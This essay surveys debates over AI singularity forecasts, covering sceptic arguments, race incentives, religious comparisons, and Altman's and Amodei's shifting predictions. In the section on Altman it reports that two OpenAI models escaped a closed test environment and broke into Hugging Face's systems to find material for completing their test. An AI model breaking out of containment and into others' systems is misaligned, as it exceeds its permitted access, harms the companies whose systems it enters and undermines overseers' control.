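| Weak sceptic | Long-run forecasts make sense, but Kurzweil uses the wrong model | Modis, Snooks |
| Strong sceptic | Nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead | The philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu |

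The camps disagree on three questions. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people would recognise it. The second is how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and how much of the past to base the forecast on. The third is whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them back. If they do, the result is a singularity. If the two keep pace, growth is steady, and if bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates.

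Fisher and Severini say that the answers to these questions can't be proved scientifically, and that transformationalists carry a heavy burden because they need favourable answers to all three. If each answer independently had an 80 per cent chance of being favourable, the chance of getting all three would be only 51 per cent.

The argument that AI will transform society requires less than this suggests. An AI system that can do an accountant's work will affect accountants whether or not philosophers agree that it is intelligent. A transformation also doesn't require exponential growth to continue, since electricity transformed factories after its basic technologies had been invented. The question about bottlenecks is partly empirical. Economists can measure how much research effort each improvement takes, although their current estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration.

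Sceptics make untested assumptions too. Fisher and Severini give as one example Modis's failed forecast that American internet use would level off at about 72 per cent, but their objection is broader. An S-curve suits internet use because a percentage can't exceed 100. Nobody has shown that technology as a whole has a comparable ceiling, so a sceptic who fits an S-curve to it assumes the slowdown that the curve then predicts.

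In January 2025, they suggested that self-improving AI might be a mirage, because systems trained on human behaviour may only copy it, and systems trained on their own output may get worse. METR later found that AI assistance had sped up Anthropic's progress, which counts against that suggestion but doesn't show that this feedback can sustain itself.

### Does belief in inevitability feed a race?

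A forecast can change the events it describes. McDonough notes that capitalists could read Marx, learn about the weaknesses of capitalism and reform it, which would help to prevent the revolution he predicted. A forecast about AI may instead help to make itself come true. Fisher and Severini argue that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company has little reason to hold back if it expects a rival to build advanced AI anyway.

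Whether belief matters this much depends on what the competitors want. Suppose two companies each value both slowing down at 4, racing while the other slows down at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. Each will then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Convincing both companies that a race is inevitable would cause one, and convincing them that it isn't could prevent it. But if racing while the other slows down is worth 5, each company does better by racing, whatever it expects its rival to do. Changing their beliefs would then not prevent a race unless someone could enforce an agreement to slow down.

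Amodei describes something close to the second case. He calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He sees no way to enforce a deal, and thinks AI is worth trillions of dollars a year. If he is right about these incentives, companies would compete for the profits even if none of their leaders had heard of the singularity, and belief in inevitability is more a result of the race than its cause. Fisher and Severini give no evidence that separates the two explanations.

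Amodei says the belief that AI will inevitably lead to doom can be self-fulfilling, but he doesn't apply the same reasoning to the belief that someone will inevitably build powerful AI. He also thinks that restricting exports of chips and chip-making equipment could slow autocracies by a few years, giving democracies time to build AI more carefully. So even on his account, governments can influence when powerful AI arrives and who builds it first.

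### The comparison with religion

Critics have long compared the singularity to the end of the world in Christian belief. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci found that popular books on AI resemble Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. Both describe an unsatisfactory present world, a perfect new one and new bodies for those who enter it. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn compared singularity thinkers with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who believed that evolution was drawing minds together towards a final "Omega Point". According to Fisher and Severini, there may be a direct historical link. Kurzweil has not discouraged the comparison, and answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists.

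The resemblance to religion is real, but an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who first proposed that the universe had expanded from a tiny initial state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his theory partly because it sounded like creation. The discovery in the 1960s of radiation left over from the early universe persuaded most of them. Forecasts of AI also need to be tested against evidence. The comparison with religion is more useful for examining how people hold a belief, for example whether they can name evidence that would change their minds, or whether they just move the date when a forecast fails.

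The origins of people's beliefs also matter when those beliefs are the evidence for a forecast. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts, who expected human-level machine intelligence by about the middle of the century. But Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who created the surveys. Many of them may have absorbed the arguments Bostrom had rejected, in which case their answers would add little independent support.

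In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of human-level AI through a group of movements, including transhumanism and the singularity movement, back to twentieth-century eugenics. According to Fisher and Severini's summary, Gebru and Torres see techno-optimism less as a scientific position than as a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and a new form of eugenics.

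The reply about ancestry applies here too. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and researchers who reject his politics use it every day. The movements that Gebru and Torres group together include both people who want to halt advanced AI and people who want to speed it up, so their shared history is a poor guide to what any of them will recommend. But the political criticism doesn't depend on the forecasts being false. If AI is about to become very powerful, it matters even more whose idea of a better humanity its developers are pursuing.

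The other side also attacks motives. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed people who worry about AI as naive ideologues or opportunists, including executives who would profit if regulation kept out competitors. Motives are a good reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't show whether it is true.

### What does Altman mean by "singularity"?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the language of the singularity more openly than most of his rivals. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In Vinge's sense, an event horizon is a limit to prediction, but Altman went on to predict that 2026 would probably bring AI systems capable of new insights, that 2027 might bring robots able to do real-world tasks, and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. *Past the event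 horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) took "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's own description was weaker, since he called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is not the same as AI updating its own code without people.

The post mostly describes accelerating change. Altman pictured progress as an exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". An exponential looks that way from every point, so the image gives no reason to think that a take-off began in 2025. His forecast for 2026 was testable and came true when AI systems solved open problems in mathematics. For 2027 he wrote only that robots "may" arrive, so their absence wouldn't refute the forecast.

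Altman went further on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for material that would help them complete the test. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the analyst Brian Jackson said that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. Neither had happened, and OpenAI could still shut the models down.

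Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, rejected Altman's claim on two other grounds. The first was that a language model can't make itself smarter, because its internal settings change only during training. This is correct about a single model, but I. J. Good's argument was about machines designing better successors, which can happen between training runs. Their second, stronger objection was that there is "no single ladder" for people and machines to climb, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Anyone who claims that AI has passed human intelligence therefore has to specify which abilities count.

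Altman didn't specify them. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Elon Musk also said that the singularity had arrived, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined the word. Bostrom compared crossing into the singularity to falling into a black hole, where everything seems the same to the traveller who passes the event horizon. If that is right, the ordinary appearance of daily life is not evidence for or against Altman's claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez warns that people could treat each new ability as another sign that the singularity has come.

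By December 2026, Altman was describing the singularity as still to come. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we are on the eve of the singularity". His statements put humanity past the event horizon in 2025, inside the singularity in July 2026 and just before it five months later. They can all be true only if he changed what he meant by "singularity".

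In December Altman seemed to have a full intelligence explosion in mind. He said he was not highly confident that fully self-improving AI would go well for people, and wanted common limits on how fast and how far it could go. According to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, one purpose of the limits would be to let people "still understand and make good predictions about the future". On this view, people have not yet passed Vinge's event horizon and can still avoid it. That makes the singularity at least partly a choice, and brings Altman closer to Popper's technological prediction than to prophecy.

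He also made his economic prediction harder to test. Sanders reports his view that AI will lower prices so much that measured output "may go down" while people become much better off. Neither fast growth nor falling output would then be evidence against him. Testing his claim would require measures of quality of life, such as how long people stay healthy or what an hour's wages can buy.

### Amodei's technological adolescence

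Amodei takes his title from a scene in the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. "I believe we are entering a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable," he writes. He imagines the same story on thousands of worlds, where a species learns to use tools, industrialises, develops nuclear weapons, and finally builds machines that think. He suggests that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, or perhaps from the control of fire.

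This stage model has the weakness Popper illustrated with his caterpillar. People know that adolescence leads to adulthood because they have watched many children grow up, but nobody has watched another civilisation grow up. The claim about the transistor is also hard to test, because it sets no deadline. If researchers had neglected neural networks for another fifty years, Amodei could still have said that powerful AI was on its way.

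His forecasts are much more precise than the image, and he doesn't use the image as evidence for them. He defines powerful AI as a system more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and available in millions of copies that work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote in January 2026 that it could be one or two years away, and that there was a very strong chance of it in the next few years. He also thought that AI might be one or two years from building its successor autonomously. This is a "singularity" in the intelligence-explosion sense, though he doesn't use the word. If powerful AI doesn't exist by the early 2030s, his forecast will have failed, whether or not adolescence is a good image.

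Amodei warns against discussing AI's risks in a quasi-religious way and says prophecies of salvation and doom are equally unhelpful. His talk of a final test that will depend on "our spirit and our soul" fits poorly with that advice. The metaphor makes the danger vivid, but it also suggests that humanity has to take the test now, which governments could still dispute.

### Preparing for an outcome without predicting it

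The best defence of these frames is that they can make people consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore. Planners at the oil company Shell did this in the early 1970s without relying on a law of history. They described a sharp rise in oil prices as one of several possible futures, and Shell's managers had already discussed the idea when prices jumped in 1973.

In his essay, Amodei similarly asks what a national security adviser should worry about if a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared in about 2027. He identifies five kinds of risk, including hostile AI, terrorism and mass unemployment. The exercise is useful even to someone who thinks the scenario unlikely. For example, a precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 2 per cent.

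A frame can also narrow the range of futures planners consider, particularly if it is the only one they use. Amodei's story about other worlds ends in either survival or disaster, and leaves out a civilisation whose AI stops improving for decades. Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves always continues. Fisher and Severini's three possible worlds are a better starting point, because they include stagnation and steady growth on equal terms with a singularity. Planners can then ask which measures make sense in all three. Independent testing of AI systems would be useful in each, while power stations built to supply an intelligence explosion could stand idle under stagnation or steady growth.
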